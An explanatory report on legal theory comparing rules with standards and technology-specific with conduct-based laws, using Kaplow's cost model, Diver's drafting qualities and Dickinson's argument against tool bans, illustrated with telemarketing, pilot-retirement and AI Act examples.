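# Rules versus standards in laws that restrict particular technologies

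## What are rules, standards and technology-specific laws?

Lawmakers who want to stop people from doing harm with a new technology can restrict the technology or forbid the harm. In 1991, for example, the United States Congress responded to complaints about unwanted calls by limiting the use of automatic telephone diallers and recorded voices. Older federal law on dishonest selling instead forbids sellers to deceive customers, whether by letter, by telephone or through a website.

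Scholars who compare these approaches borrow their terms from an older debate about how definite a law should be. That debate concerns when a law's content is determined, which is a separate question from whether the law mentions a technology. Treating the two questions as one causes much confusion.

### Rules and standards

A rule is a law whose content lawmakers settle before people act, so applying it takes only findings of simple fact, whereas a standard is a law whose content a judge or official settles after people act. *Rules Versus Standards* (Louis Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis of the choice between the two, makes this distinction based on timing and illustrates it with speeding. A ban on driving "over 55 miles per hour" is a rule, because any driver can read the limit and the speedometer beforehand. A ban on driving at "excessive speed" is a standard, because somebody has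 to decide afterward whether, for example, 62 miles per hour on a wet road at dusk was excessive.

The two laws could condemn the same drivers, but they differ in who decides how fast is too fast, and when. Under the rule, the legislature decides once, in advance, for everyone, while under the standard a court decides later for the driver in front of it. In Kaplow's cost model, which is built on this difference, rules typically cost more to create and standards cost more to interpret and apply.

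Kaplow also distinguished timing from complexity. A legislature could write a hundred speed limits, one for each combination of road, weather and vehicle, and the result would still be a rule, because a driver could look up the limit before setting off. People who complain that a rule is crude are often objecting to its simplicity rather than to its being set in advance.

Few real laws consist purely of rules or purely of standards. The Telemarketing Sales Rule, which the US consumer-protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), enforces, contains both. Its section *Abusive telemarketing acts or practices*, in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, forbids telemarketers to ring someone repeatedly "with intent to annoy, abuse, or harass". Applying that standard requires a judgment about the caller's purpose. Under the same section, a telemarketer "abandons" a call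 by failing to connect a sales representative within two seconds of the greeting, a rule that can be applied by timing the delay.

Lawmakers also add standards to rules that have proved too narrow. *The Patterns of Digital Deception* (Gregory Dickinson, 2024) describes how Congress listed forbidden drugs by chemical name in 1970. In 1986 it added a ban on substances "substantially similar" in structure and effect to the most tightly controlled drugs. The terms "rule" and "standard" therefore suit single provisions, or even single phrases, better than whole statutes.

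### Tools and conduct

A technology-specific law applies only when someone uses a named technology, while a conduct-based law applies to an act or a harm regardless of the technology involved. A recent technology-specific example is the European Union AI Act's prohibition on AI-generated intimate images of people who have not consented and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The prohibition does not cover a person who forges such a picture by hand, though that person may break other laws.

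In this report, a "tool ban" is a technology-specific rule that forbids or heavily restricts all or nearly all uses of a tool. The EU prohibition is technology-specific but is not a tool ban, because it does not restrict the many other uses of image generators.

Laws about tools are often rules, and laws about conduct are often standards, because a machine is easier to describe in advance than wrongful conduct. But some laws about tools are standards, and some laws about conduct are rules.

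The American law on automatic diallers is a tool rule. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act, codified in the U.S. Code as *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*, forbids calls to mobile phones, hospital rooms and emergency lines with an "automatic telephone dialing system" or an artificial or prerecorded voice, unless the call is for an emergency or the recipient has consented. Congress defined the dialling system as equipment with the capacity to store or produce numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and to dial them. A court applying the ban asks what equipment the caller used, what sort of line the call reached and whether the recipient had consented, but it does not need to ask whether the call was fraudulent.

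Article 5 of the AI Act contains a tool standard. Its first prohibition, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, covers AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The techniques must also materially distort someone's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The prohibition applies only to AI systems, but it leaves nearly everything else open, including what counts as manipulative, how much impairment is appreciable and which harms are significant. In *Prohibited practices*, Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, tells firms that applying Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment.

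The Telemarketing Sales Rule also contains a conduct rule. Without prior consent, telemarketers may not call a person's home before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m., local time, whether a person or a machine dials the number. The rule still presupposes a telephone, so it doesn't cover a salesman who knocks on the door at 10 p.m. Whether a law counts as technology-specific therefore depends partly on which alternatives are being compared. This rule is not specific to any one way of placing a sales call.

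The conduct standard is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, in Title 15 of the U.S. Code. It declares "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce" unlawful and leaves the Commission and the courts to decide, case by case, which practices those are.

| | Rule (lawmakers settle the content beforehand) | Standard (a judge or official settles it afterwards) |
|---|---|---|
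| **Tool** | Telephone Consumer Protection Act: no autodialled or prerecorded calls to mobile phones without consent | EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a): no AI systems that manipulate or deceive people in ways that cause significant harm |
| **Conduct** | Telemarketing Sales Rule: no sales calls to homes before 8 a.m. or after 9 p.m. without consent | FTC Act, section 5: no unfair or deceptive acts or practices |

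People arguing about tool bans usually compare a rule that names a technology (top left cell) with a standard that doesn't (bottom right), which combines two separate issues. Someone may object to the autodialler law because it names a machine, in which case a conduct rule such as the limit on calling hours would answer the complaint. If they object to its rigidity instead, a standard would answer the complaint, even if it still named the machine.

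### How well a law fits its purpose

A law is over-inclusive to the extent that its wording covers cases that its purpose gives no reason to cover, and under-inclusive to the extent that its wording misses cases that its purpose does give reason to cover. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, describes these errors as too much regulation and too little.

The same law can be both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. Dickinson's example of over-inclusion is a 55-mile-per-hour limit that prohibits, for no good reason, a professional driver from doing sixty in a well-kept roadster on an empty highway. The same limit permits driving at fifty on black ice. Changing the number does not help much. A limit of 65 would allow the professional to do sixty, but it would also allow some drivers to go faster than they should. To reduce both errors, the lawmaker has to make the law depend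 on weather or traffic as well as speed.

Definitions of technology go wrong in the same way. Suppose a statute regulated AI, defined as systems that can achieve goals in the world. Schuett points out that this definition would cover game-playing programs, which need no regulation. It would exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because the car fails to achieve its goals, even though regulators should worry about such systems.

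Whether a law covers too much or too little depends on its purpose, and people can disagree about that purpose. If the autodialler law exists to stop fraud, it is over-inclusive when it blocks an automated reminder from a dentist to a patient who never agreed to such calls. If it exists to protect people from interruption, blocking the reminder serves its purpose. Counting cases also doesn't settle how badly a law fits its purpose, since one dangerous use that the law misses may matter more than a thousand harmless ones that it blocks.

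### Diver's three qualities

Fit is only part of what makes a law well drafted. Colin Diver, in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), set out three qualities that a drafter should want:

- **Transparency:** the words have well-defined meanings that everyone in the relevant community accepts.
- **Accessibility:** people can apply the law to a concrete situation without excessive difficulty or effort.
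- **Congruence:** the law produces the behaviour that its makers wanted. Over- and under-inclusion are failures of congruence.

Diver tried them out on a law about when airline pilots must retire, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's rule of 1959. He supposed that the policymaker already has a rough aim in economic terms. A pilot should stop when the expected cost of letting him continue exceeds the benefit. The cost is the risk of accidents he might cause multiplied by their consequences, and the benefit is the saving from not having to find and train a replacement. In symbols, the pilot should retire when

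*p × h > r*,

where *p* is the probability of an accident, *h* the harm it would do and *r* the cost of a replacement. With invented figures: if keeping a pilot for another year adds a one-in-100,000 chance of a crash costing $1 billion, the expected cost is $10,000. If replacing him would cost more than that, he should keep flying.

No airline could run its roster on that formula, so the drafter has to put it into words. Diver compared three attempts.

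The simplest rule forbids anyone to pilot a commercial airliner after turning sixty. Everyone knows what a sixtieth birthday is, and checking someone's age takes seconds, so the rule is highly transparent and accessible. But its congruence is poor, because it grounds many pilots who should keep flying and may let others fly who should not.

Another version bars anyone who "poses an unreasonable risk of an accident" from flying. People will read "unreasonable" in widely different ways, even though the wording seems to state the policymaker's aim in plain English. Diver also doubted that this version is as easy to apply as it looks, because judging the risk may require as many smaller inquiries, into eyesight, heart, experience and so on, as a long statute would spell out. Even its congruence is uncertain, because officials may not take "unreasonable" to mean "costing more than it saves".

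The remaining version consists of tables that list the disqualifying combinations of age, experience, hours flown, blood pressure, heart rate, eyesight and other measurements. Diver called this version "commendably objective", and it may sort risky pilots from safe ones accurately, but it is laborious to use. In Kaplow's terms, the tables are as much a rule as the birthday cutoff is, because their content exists before any pilot reports for work. A rule can fit its purpose closely if lawmakers, pilots and inspectors will put up with its length.

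Diver thought that even a cleverer draft could not have all three qualities, and he went through the obvious candidates. A drafter who keeps the age limit but adds an exception for especially robust pilots in their sixties must define "robust". "Reasonably healthy" is unclear. A test of pressing 150 pounds and running five miles in forty minutes is clear but has little to do with flying. A full medical definition would require the tables again. The drafter could instead keep "unreasonable risk" and add a list of factors to consider, such as age, physical condition, alertness, skill and experience. Pilots learn little from the list until someone also specifies what each factor means and how much it weighs, and by then the law is harder to use or fits its aim less well.

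Diver also warned against judging a law by its wording alone. If pilots and inspectors all understood "unreasonable risk" to mean "older than sixty", the vague law would be exactly as transparent as one that states the age. In principle, one could measure the three qualities by giving a random sample of the law's audience a set of hypothetical cases. Agreement among respondents would indicate transparency, agreement with the answers the lawmaker wanted would indicate congruence, and the time or money respondents spent would indicate accessibility. Diver regarded even these measures as expensive proxies. A law can be transparent without being congruent. Diver's example was a law barring pilots whose surnames end in a vowel, which respondents would all interpret the same way but which would do nothing for safety.

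### Technology neutrality, design and performance

A law is technology-neutral when it applies the same way whichever technology a person uses, as with a ban on deceiving customers by any means. Such a law may still burden some technologies more than others if people use those technologies more often for the conduct it forbids.

For laws that require something rather than forbid it, regulators make a related distinction between design standards and performance standards. *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*, by Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, gives the example of cars. A design standard requires manufacturers to fit a specific type of catalytic converter, while a performance standard limits emissions and lets each manufacturer choose how to meet the limit. The word "standard" is confusing here because a numerical emission limit is a rule in the sense used above, since anyone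 can read what it requires before the car leaves the factory.

Performance standards leave room for cheaper or better methods, but performance can be hard to measure, and firms can be left unsure what will satisfy the standard. Montgomery and colleagues note that under a design standard, a firm that installs the required device can be confident that it complies. A tool ban resembles a design standard in that lawmakers, not firms, decide about the means. But it rules out one means and leaves the rest open, so it does not by itself identify a method that is sure to be lawful.

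The Telemarketing Sales Rule contains a performance standard for technology that doesn't specify which technology to use. A telemarketer can avoid liability for abandoned calls if, among other conditions, it uses technology that keeps them to no more than three per cent of the calls people answer.

### Dickinson's argument against tool bans

Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, brought these ideas together in an argument about online fraud. His targets are American laws and bills that restrict techniques useful to swindlers. One is A/B testing, in which a company shows different versions of a page to different groups of users and compares the results. Another is "dark patterns", meaning interface designs such as prechecked boxes that push people towards a choice. Generative AI is a third. He concludes that legislators should leave such tools alone. General law already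 forbids deception, and he would enforce it better by combining private lawsuits with government action against the frauds that private lawsuits cannot reach. His case against tool bans has four premises:

1. **Tool bans are rules.** To learn whether a restriction applies, a court needs to settle only simple questions of fact, such as whether the defendant used the named technology. Tool bans therefore face the usual trade-off: rules are preferable where certainty matters more than accuracy, and standards where accuracy matters more.

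2. **Tool bans fit badly when a tool has many uses.** The technologies behind online deception are the ones that honest businesses run on, so a restriction on all uses impedes the good along with the bad. It also misses much of the bad, because swindlers switch to other methods or ignore the law. Dickinson makes an exception for things with few good uses outside a narrow field, and his example is prescription narcotics.

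3. **Tool bans bring firms little certainty.** A rule lets a firm plan with confidence only if no vaguer law governs the same decision. A company that obeys every restriction on A/B testing must still satisfy the FTC Act, the consumer-protection statutes of fifty states and the common law of fraud. It can know in advance that it has broken the tool rule, but it cannot know in advance that it has complied with the law as a whole.

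4. **Budgets and pressure to act explain tool bans, and deliberation does not.** Dickinson would have less quarrel with lawmakers who had weighed certainty against accuracy and chosen certainty. He sees no sign that they did. In his account, regulators with limited money and a flood of fraud reports favour rules because rules are cheap to police, and in a crisis they feel pressed to do something even when the available options are poor.

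## When does a definite rule cost less than a flexible standard?

Dickinson's point that rules are cheap to police belongs to a line of economic work that goes back to the 1970s. Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, argued that legislatures should decide how precise to make a law based on its total cost. They expected rules to be more common where conduct varies little from case to case. They also saw that laws need revising more often when the conditions they describe keep changing.

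### Costs at three stages

A law creates costs when lawmakers write it, when people decide how to behave under it, and when officials or courts apply it to what people did. Kaplow compared rules and standards at each stage. He later used toxic waste as an illustration in an encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997).

Suppose legislators want to keep dangerous chemicals out of the water supply. To write a rule, they have to list the chemicals, which means paying for studies and deciding how much of each one is safe. A standard that forbids releasing "hazardous substances" costs less to write because it lets them skip that work.

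If the law sets only a standard, other people may have to work out what it requires. Under a rule, a factory manager with a drum of solvent to dispose of can check a list in minutes. Under a standard, she has to find out how the solvent affects drinking water and guess how a judge would view that effect, so she will probably pay a chemist and a lawyer. Her added expense, compared with checking a list, is the standard's extra advice cost. If she pours the solvent away and an inspector brings a case, the court has to consider the same questions again. The court's added expense, compared with consulting a list, is the extra enforcement cost.

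Lawmakers pay for a rule once, when they write it, while a standard adds costs each time someone has to work out what it requires. Kaplow concluded that rules work best for common activities, such as the use of chemicals in dry cleaning and automotive fluids. Many small businesses handle these chemicals, few could discover the environmental effects on their own, and it would be wasteful for each to try. If hardly anyone uses a chemical, lawmakers might spend heavily on rules for situations that never arise.

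Cheaper legal advice also changes what people do. When firms can easily learn what the law forbids, fewer give up harmless activities out of caution or go ahead with harmful ones because they wrongly believe they are safe from penalties. Kaplow thought a rule could have this advantage even if a court applying the standard would have drawn finer distinctions than the rule does. Those distinctions affect behaviour only if people can foresee them.

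Like Diver, Kaplow looked beyond a law's wording. He treated a ban on "hazardous substances" as essentially a rule if everyone knows courts will rely on a recent government study of such substances.

### The break-even point

The appendix to Kaplow's 1992 article puts the comparison into algebra. In simplified notation:

- *k* is the extra cost of making the rule;
- *c* is the extra amount each person spends on advice under the standard;
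- *e* is the extra cost of deciding each case under the standard;
- *n* is the number of people who face the decision;
- *p* is the chance that any one of them ends up in a case.

Assume for now that everyone takes advice and that no court decision affects later ones. The standard then adds *c* for each of *n* people, or *nc* in all. About *np* of them end up in a case, and each case costs an extra *e*, so enforcement adds *npe*. The standard is cheaper only when

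*k > nc + npe*.

Suppose officials want to stop telemarketers from calling people and leaving them with a silent line. They could research how much silence people will tolerate and set a limit of two seconds, the figure in the Telemarketing Sales Rule. Or they could forbid "unreasonable" silences and let the courts decide. Suppose the rule costs $2 million more to make, but under the standard each firm spends an extra $10,000 on advice about how long is unreasonable. One firm in twenty ends up in court, and each case costs an extra $100,000 because both sides call experts.

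The standard then costs an extra $15,000 per firm: $10,000 for advice and, on average, $5,000 for enforcement (0.05 × $100,000). The rule and the standard break even at about 133 firms ($2 million ÷ $15,000). With 1,000 firms, the standard costs $15 million extra, against $2 million for the rule. With 20 firms, it costs $300,000 extra, and the officials would do better to leave the question to the courts.

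Two-thirds of the rule's saving in this example comes from advice, which doesn't appear in court records. Even if nobody brought a case, the rule would pay for itself at 200 firms. For this reason, Kaplow warned against judging the need for a rule by the number of reported cases. A field may produce little litigation because many people comply, and a rule would still make compliance cheaper for all of them. Heavy litigation doesn't always mean a rule is needed, either. Courts hear many negligence disputes, but some kinds arise from circumstances so unusual that writing a rule for them in advance would not have been useful.

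The number *n* therefore has to count people who face the same question. If 1,000 firms faced 1,000 unrelated questions, each needing its own $2 million study, a full set of rules would cost $2 billion and save $15 million. This is why Ehrlich and Posner's point about similar conduct matters. A large industry gives lawmakers a reason to write a rule only if one rule can answer a question that many members share.

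### When people do not take advice

Many people never consult a lawyer. If nobody takes advice under either law, the advice term disappears, and the standard is cheaper only when *k > npe*. In the telemarketing example, the rule then saves only $5,000 per firm, and the break-even point rises to 400 firms.

People may also take advice under the rule but not under the standard, because looking up a number is cheap and investigating what "unreasonable" means is not. In that case the rule leads them to spend money they would otherwise have kept. In return they make better decisions, since they can go ahead with what the law permits and avoid what it forbids. Let *a* be the price of advice under the rule and *b* the average value of those better decisions. The standard is cheaper only when

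*k > n(b − a) + npe*.

People who buy advice at price *a* but refuse it at *a + c* must expect it to be worth at least *a* but less than *a + c*. So *b − a* lies between zero and *c*, and the break-even point falls between the figures for the other two situations. For example, if advice under the two-second rule costs $1,000 and is worth $7,000, the rule saves $11,000 per firm, counting enforcement, and pays for itself at about 182 firms.

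| Who takes advice | The standard is cheaper only when | Break-even point in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, under either law | *k > nc + npe* | 133 firms |
| People under the rule, but not under the standard | *k > n(b − a) + npe* | 182 firms |
| Nobody | *k > npe* | 400 firms |

This reasoning assumes that advice is worth as much to society as it is to the person who buys it. Kaplow noted that this holds in the simplest setting, where people pay for all the harm they do and courts make no predictable errors. The two values can differ if courts err, if people misjudge what advice is worth, or if people use it to get around the law.

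Detailed rules can be worth having even if most people never read them, because the people who most need the detail look it up. Kaplow gave the example of rules about which roads lorries carrying hazardous materials may use. Most drivers rarely carry such loads and will ignore the rules, while the firms that carry them every week will learn them thoroughly.

### When a court decision turns a standard into a rule

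In many legal systems, a court's decision guides or binds later courts. If a court holds that any silence longer than two seconds is unreasonable, every telemarketer can read the decision, and the standard has become a rule on that point. Kaplow described precedent as this kind of conversion, which may be only partial.

Precedent can make a standard seem cheaper than a rule. If each firm has a one-in-twenty chance of facing a case, about twenty firms will act, on average, before one of them ends up in court. Together they spend an extra $200,000 on advice, and the case costs an extra $100,000. If the decision settles the matter at once, the standard adds only about $300,000 in total, however many firms come later. The $2 million rule then seems too expensive even for an industry of 1,000 firms.

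But this saving depends on a court working out for $100,000 what officials needed $2 million to find out. Kaplow assumed that the cost of working out the law's content is only postponed until a court sets the precedent. If so, the standard eventually costs the same $2 million, plus the $200,000 that firms spent on advice in the meantime. The only saving then comes from paying later, and its size depends on how often people do what the law governs.

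If 100 firms a year face the decision, the act that leads to the first case will come after about ten weeks. At 5 per cent interest, delaying a $2 million bill for ten weeks saves about $20,000, far less than the extra advice costs. If only two firms a year face it, the wait is about ten years and the delay saves about $770,000. There is also a fair chance that the question will never reach a court. Precedent therefore strengthens the case for a standard much more when the activity is rare than when it is common.

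Lawsuits also take time. If the court takes three years to reach a decision, another 300 firms, at 100 a year, will have paid for the more expensive advice in the meantime, at a cost of $3 million. That is more than the total cost of the rule, so the standard costs more even if the court itself spends little. Kaplow was struck by how courts leave some important legal questions unanswered for years or even decades, although everybody recognises that they are open.

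The best reason to wait before writing a definite rule is that lawmakers may learn something in the meantime. Kaplow granted this, but he doubted that lawsuits are a good way to learn. Each case provides only one data point, from whichever dispute happened to reach court, whereas a government can commission a study right away.

*A Theory of Rational Jurisprudence* (Baker and Mezzetti, 2010) models judges who don't know the best rule at the outset and have limited resources for finding it. They investigate some cases fully and decide others by mechanically applying precedent. In the model, the law settles into a mixture of efficient and inefficient rules, and how inefficient it becomes depends on how much investigation costs compared with mistakes. A precedent that costs $100,000 may therefore be a worse rule than the one the officials would have written for $2 million.

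### How long a rule has to last

A rule has to stay useful long enough to recover its cost. If 100 telemarketers face the question of silent calls each year, the two-second limit saves $1.5 million annually and pays for itself in 16 months. With ten telemarketers a year, it would take more than 13 years. If phones began to screen calls automatically after six months, so that nobody heard the silence, most of the $2 million spent on the rule would be wasted.

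Fon and Parisi (2004), in *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, built this problem into a model. A lawmaker chooses *s*, the law's degree of detail, to make the following as large as possible:

*N × V(s, ω) − F(s) − N × C(s)*

Here *N* is how often the law applies and *ω* is how fast it goes out of date. *V* is the value of the law each time it applies, *F* is the cost of making it, and *C* is the cost of deciding a case. Fon and Parisi assumed that adding detail makes the law more valuable and cases cheaper to decide, with diminishing returns, and that each addition costs more to write than the one before. They also assumed that detail adds less value when the law goes out of date quickly. The lawmaker should keep adding detail until the last addition costs as much to write as it gains over all the law's applications.

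Lawmakers should therefore write more detailed laws for matters that come up often and less detailed ones for matters that change fast. When a matter both comes up more often and changes faster, the model gives no general answer. Fon and Parisi had booming areas of law in mind, and a popular new technology is likely to be similar. In the telemarketing example, if the number of firms facing the question rose from 100 to 400 a year, the rule would pay for itself in four months instead of 16, so it could go out of date four times as fast and still break even. Rapid change by itself therefore doesn't show that lawmakers should have chosen a standard.

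In the full model, lawmakers should also write less detail when laws are hard to amend or fit with existing ones, and more when specialised courts will apply them. Complexity has no clear effect, because it makes a detailed law more expensive to write but also makes cases more expensive to decide without one.

Fon and Parisi looked for these patterns by counting articles in European civil codes. The French code of 1804 had 387 articles on contracts and sales but only five on torts, which are wrongs such as negligently injuring someone. They attribute the small number of tort articles to the industrial revolution, which was making older lists of specific wrongs obsolete. The German code of 1900 had 30 articles on torts, and draft European and Israeli codes from 2004 had 62 and 54. They argue that the kinds of accidents people suffer were changing more slowly by then.

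Fon and Parisi call their historical evidence anecdotal, which seems right. Germany was industrialising rapidly in 1900, so on this reasoning its tort law should have been short too, yet it had six times as many articles as France's. Fon and Parisi themselves cite rapid change in the early twentieth century to explain why codes of the period had so little on agency, the law on acting for someone else. But they attribute the drop in the number of contract articles, from 387 in France to 273 in Germany, to the need to unify diverse legal regimes.

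Kaplow was less worried about change. Lawmakers can revise a rule, as they regularly do with tax codes and environmental regulations, and people benefit from its guidance in the meantime. A standard can adapt without being amended, but then people have to pay for advice about how it will be applied. Kaplow saw little sign that rule-heavy fields of law change more slowly than courts' applications of the negligence standard.

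Lawmakers do not always revise their rules, however. Salvador (2026), in *A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change*, reviewed 62 works on laws that had gone out of date. The complaint in the earlier ones was that legislatures were good at passing statutes but slow to repeal them. Salvador distinguishes four ways a law can become obsolete: people stop obeying or enforcing it, it no longer achieves its aim, the aim becomes irrelevant, or the law starts to do harm that its makers did not foresee. The difference matters for the 16-month figure because a rule that everyone ignores only stops saving money, while a harmful one keeps costing people money until it is repealed.

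Lawmakers could also wait before legislating. *Real Options Theory for Law Makers* treats the timing of a law as an investment decision, in which the option to delay has value. In fields with a lot of innovation, waiting lets lawmakers collect more information before they commit. They don't need to wait as long to pass a less precise law, because it leaves more room to adapt later. On this view, a legislature facing a new technology might pass a standard now even if it would be wise to delay a detailed rule.

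### What regulators can learn from firms

Lawmakers need some facts that only the firms they regulate know. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) studies a regulator that knows how much good a precaution would do but not what it would cost each firm. To write a rule, the regulator has to guess those costs. Under a standard, it can tell firms to take "due care", watch what they do, and only then decide what to require.

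Their main example is easier to follow in dollars. A safeguard benefits other people by $500,000. It costs some firms $100,000 and others $1 million, so ideally only the low-cost firms would install it, but the regulator must set one requirement for all firms. Nobody knows what share of firms have low costs, and every share from none to all is equally likely. A firm that has to change course after the regulator decides pays another $50,000.

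A regulator writing a rule has only the average cost to rely on. With half the firms expected in each group, that average is $550,000, which is more than the benefit, so the best rule is one that requires nothing.

Under the standard, low-cost firms install the safeguard and high-cost firms do not, because each firm treats its own costs as evidence of other firms' costs. A high-cost firm infers that other firms probably have high costs too and that the regulator will be lenient. The regulator learns the share of low-cost firms by counting the safeguards. If that share is more than 55 per cent, the regulator requires every firm to have the safeguard. Otherwise it requires nothing, and the low-cost firms remove theirs.

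If 80 per cent of firms have low costs, the standard produces an average net gain of $210,000 per firm, even after the late installations. If only 30 per cent do, it wastes $15,000 per firm on safeguards that firms install and then remove. Averaged over all possible shares of low-cost firms, the gain is about $76,000 per firm, compared with zero for the rule. When Kotowski and colleagues made shares near one half more likely, so that the regulator had less to learn, the gain fell to about $46,000.

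The regulator learns this only if firms can change course cheaply. If changing course costs more than the $100,000 that low-cost firms pay for the safeguard, those firms no longer risk installing it while the others go without it. All the firms then start out doing the same thing, so the regulator learns nothing from watching them, and the best rule does at least as well as the standard.

A very large firm can also exploit a standard. A dominant bank might hold too little capital, knowing that the regulator will be reluctant to force an expensive correction later. A rule removes that opportunity because the regulator moves first. But Kotowski and colleagues found that a standard can work better than a rule for a single firm when the cost of changing course is neither very low nor very high. The firm then takes the precaution at the start and drops it later only if its costs are high.

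They suggest that similar reasoning could apply to prohibitions. Their example is the Volcker Rule, an American limit on banks' trading on their own account. Banks that expect such a law will avoid some activities in advance, which makes the regulator more likely to prohibit those activities. Similarly, a regulator considering a ban on a tool could learn something from which firms stop using it under a vaguer law and which continue.

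Kotowski and colleagues leave out the costs that Kaplow counted. Their regulator has already done its research, and enforcement costs next to nothing. To put the two analyses together, let *g* be the average gain per firm from what the regulator learns, after subtracting the cost of changing course. The standard is then the better choice when

*k + ng > nc + npe*.

With 1,000 telemarketers, the standard costs $13 million more than the rule in total, so the standard is the better choice only if what the regulator learns is worth more than $13,000 per firm.

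### Laws with the same content

Kaplow's own formula has no term like *g* because it compares a rule and a standard with identical content. In the telemarketing example, the limit is two seconds whether officials set it beforehand or a court sets it afterwards, and only the cost of determining it differs. The formula therefore leaves out any harm a rule does by covering the wrong cases. Kaplow treated that harm as mainly a question of how detailed the law is.

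Lawmakers cannot use the formula to choose between a ban on automatic diallers and a ban on deceptive calls, because the two bans have different content. If enough callers face the same question, the formula shows that settling the answer in advance is cheaper than leaving it to the courts. But a rule about conduct would also settle the answer in advance, so the formula gives no reason to prefer a rule about machines.

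## Why do tool bans catch harmless uses?

Kaplow argued that a rule could in principle fit the facts exactly as well as a standard, if lawmakers wrote into the statute every distinction a judge would draw. He called this the "rule equivalent to the standard". Lawyers often say that rules fit badly because lawmakers set them in advance, and that standards fit well because a judge can look at the facts. Kaplow thought this comparison unfair because people who make it usually compare a simple rule with a detailed standard, then attribute the better fit to the judge deciding later rather than to the standard's greater detail.

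Standards can also be crude. If judges treated every speed above 55 miles per hour as excessive, a ban on "excessive speed" would fit no better than a fixed limit of 55. Kaplow attributes misfit to a law's simplicity, regardless of who decides its content or when.

### Harmful and harmless chemicals

Kaplow used the example of a group of chemicals, some harmful and some harmless. A simple law treats them all alike, while a detailed law separates the harmful ones from the rest. The detailed law can be a rule, such as a list of the harmful chemicals, or a standard that leaves a court to determine which ones are harmful.

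Suppose that half the drums of solvent that factories throw away would each do $3,000 of damage to a river, that the other half would do none, and that safe disposal costs $1,000 a drum. A rule requiring safe disposal of every drum is better than no law, because it prevents an average of $1,500 of damage per drum. But it is over-inclusive, because factories spend $1,000 on each harmless drum for nothing. A more detailed rule that listed the harmful solvents would save them an average of $500 per drum, so the detail would be worth having if compiling the list cost less than that.

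A standard that makes factories pay for whatever damage they do draws the same distinction as the list, but the factory manager first has to learn which kind of drum she has. If a laboratory test costs $800, she won't order one, because it would save her the $1,000 cost of safe disposal only half the time. Without a test, pouring a drum away would cost her an average of $1,500 in damages, so she disposes of every drum safely, as the simple rule would have required. A court would have let her pour the harmless drums away, but she never finds out which ones they are, so the finer distinction saves her nothing. If the test cost $300, she would order it and save an average of $200 per drum.

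A tool ban is about as simple as a law can be, since applying it depends mainly on whether someone used the tool. It catches harmless uses when using the tool is poor evidence of harm. Lawmakers can make a ban match harm more closely by adding other conditions, as Congress did in the autodialler law by exempting emergency calls and calls made with consent. Each added condition takes effort to write and to check.

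### How far the tool and the harm overlap

Some tools are better evidence of harm than others. Dickinson asks how much a technology overlaps with the uses of it that lawmakers want to stop. He uses this test to justify his exception for prescription narcotics, but says the answer might be different if the narcotics were also an important fuel or fertiliser. Ammonium nitrate is a fertiliser that can be dangerous, and the law permits it under strict controls.

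A/B testing overlaps far less with deception, so restricting every use of it is, in Dickinson's comparison, like taxing the good uses.

A restriction on a tool with many good uses can still spare most of them if they are easy to recognise and exempt. Narcotics have many good uses in medicine, and the law can protect most of these because they go through doctors and pharmacists, whom the state can license. The good uses of A/B testing are harder to exempt because they are scattered across thousands of companies and no profession controls access to the tool.

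Dickinson also accepts rules against some uses of negative-option marketing, in which customers have to opt out to avoid a purchase. He thinks the practice has few desirable uses, but that is less obvious than it is for narcotics outside medicine. For example, a magazine subscription that renews until the reader cancels is a negative option, and many readers are happy with theirs.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to AI in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. Systems that score job applicants, borrowers or tenants raise much the same worries about fairness and accountability, so one set of safeguards can cover them. The risks of a general-purpose model vary with its use. It can put unsuitable material in a children's story, invent facts or leak client secrets when drafting a legal document, or write insecure code. The features these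 uses share are mostly technical, such as the size of the model or the computing power behind it. Regulators like such features because they are easy to define and measure, but Wang and colleagues argue that they are often poor proxies for harm. They recommend regulating uses and effects instead, and relying on technical proxies sparingly.

### When a ban does more good than harm

Overlap alone does not show whether a ban is worthwhile, because a few harmful uses can do more damage than many harmless ones do good. The following inequality is this report's own illustration of the trade-off and does not come from Dickinson. Let

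- *q* be the share of uses that are harmful;
- *H* be the harm each of them does, less any good it does;
- *B* be the net loss from stopping a harmless use, after the user has switched to the next-best method;
- *s* be the share of the harm that continues by other means, or because people ignore the ban.

Leaving aside the cost of making and enforcing the law, a ban brings a gain only if

*q(1 − s)H > (1 − q)B*.

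Suppose 2 per cent of a tool's uses are harmful, each harmful use does 1,000 units of harm, and stopping a harmless use loses 10 units of benefit. If 60 per cent of the harm continues despite a ban, the ban prevents an average of 8 units of harm per use (0.02 × 0.4 × 1,000) but loses 9.8 units of benefit (0.98 × 10), so it fails. If only 40 per cent continues, the ban prevents 12 units of harm for the same loss, so it succeeds. The ban breaks even when 51 per cent of the harm continues.

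Ninety-eight uses in every hundred are harmless in both cases, so the number of harmless uses does not by itself show that a ban is unjustified. The severity of the harmful uses also matters a great deal. If each did 100 units of harm instead of 1,000, a ban that stopped all of them would still do more harm than good, because it would prevent an average of 2 units of harm per use but lose 9.8 units of benefit.

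When a tool is easy to replace, swindlers can carry on without it, which raises *s*, but so can honest users, which lowers *B*. If *B* were only 5, the ban would succeed even if 60 per cent of the harm continued (8 against 4.9). Dickinson's complaints that swindlers will switch methods and that honest firms will lose a valuable tool therefore weaken each other, unless swindlers find it easier to switch than honest firms do. His case is stronger if swindlers ignore the ban, which he thinks more likely, because then most of the harm continues and only honest firms give up the tool.

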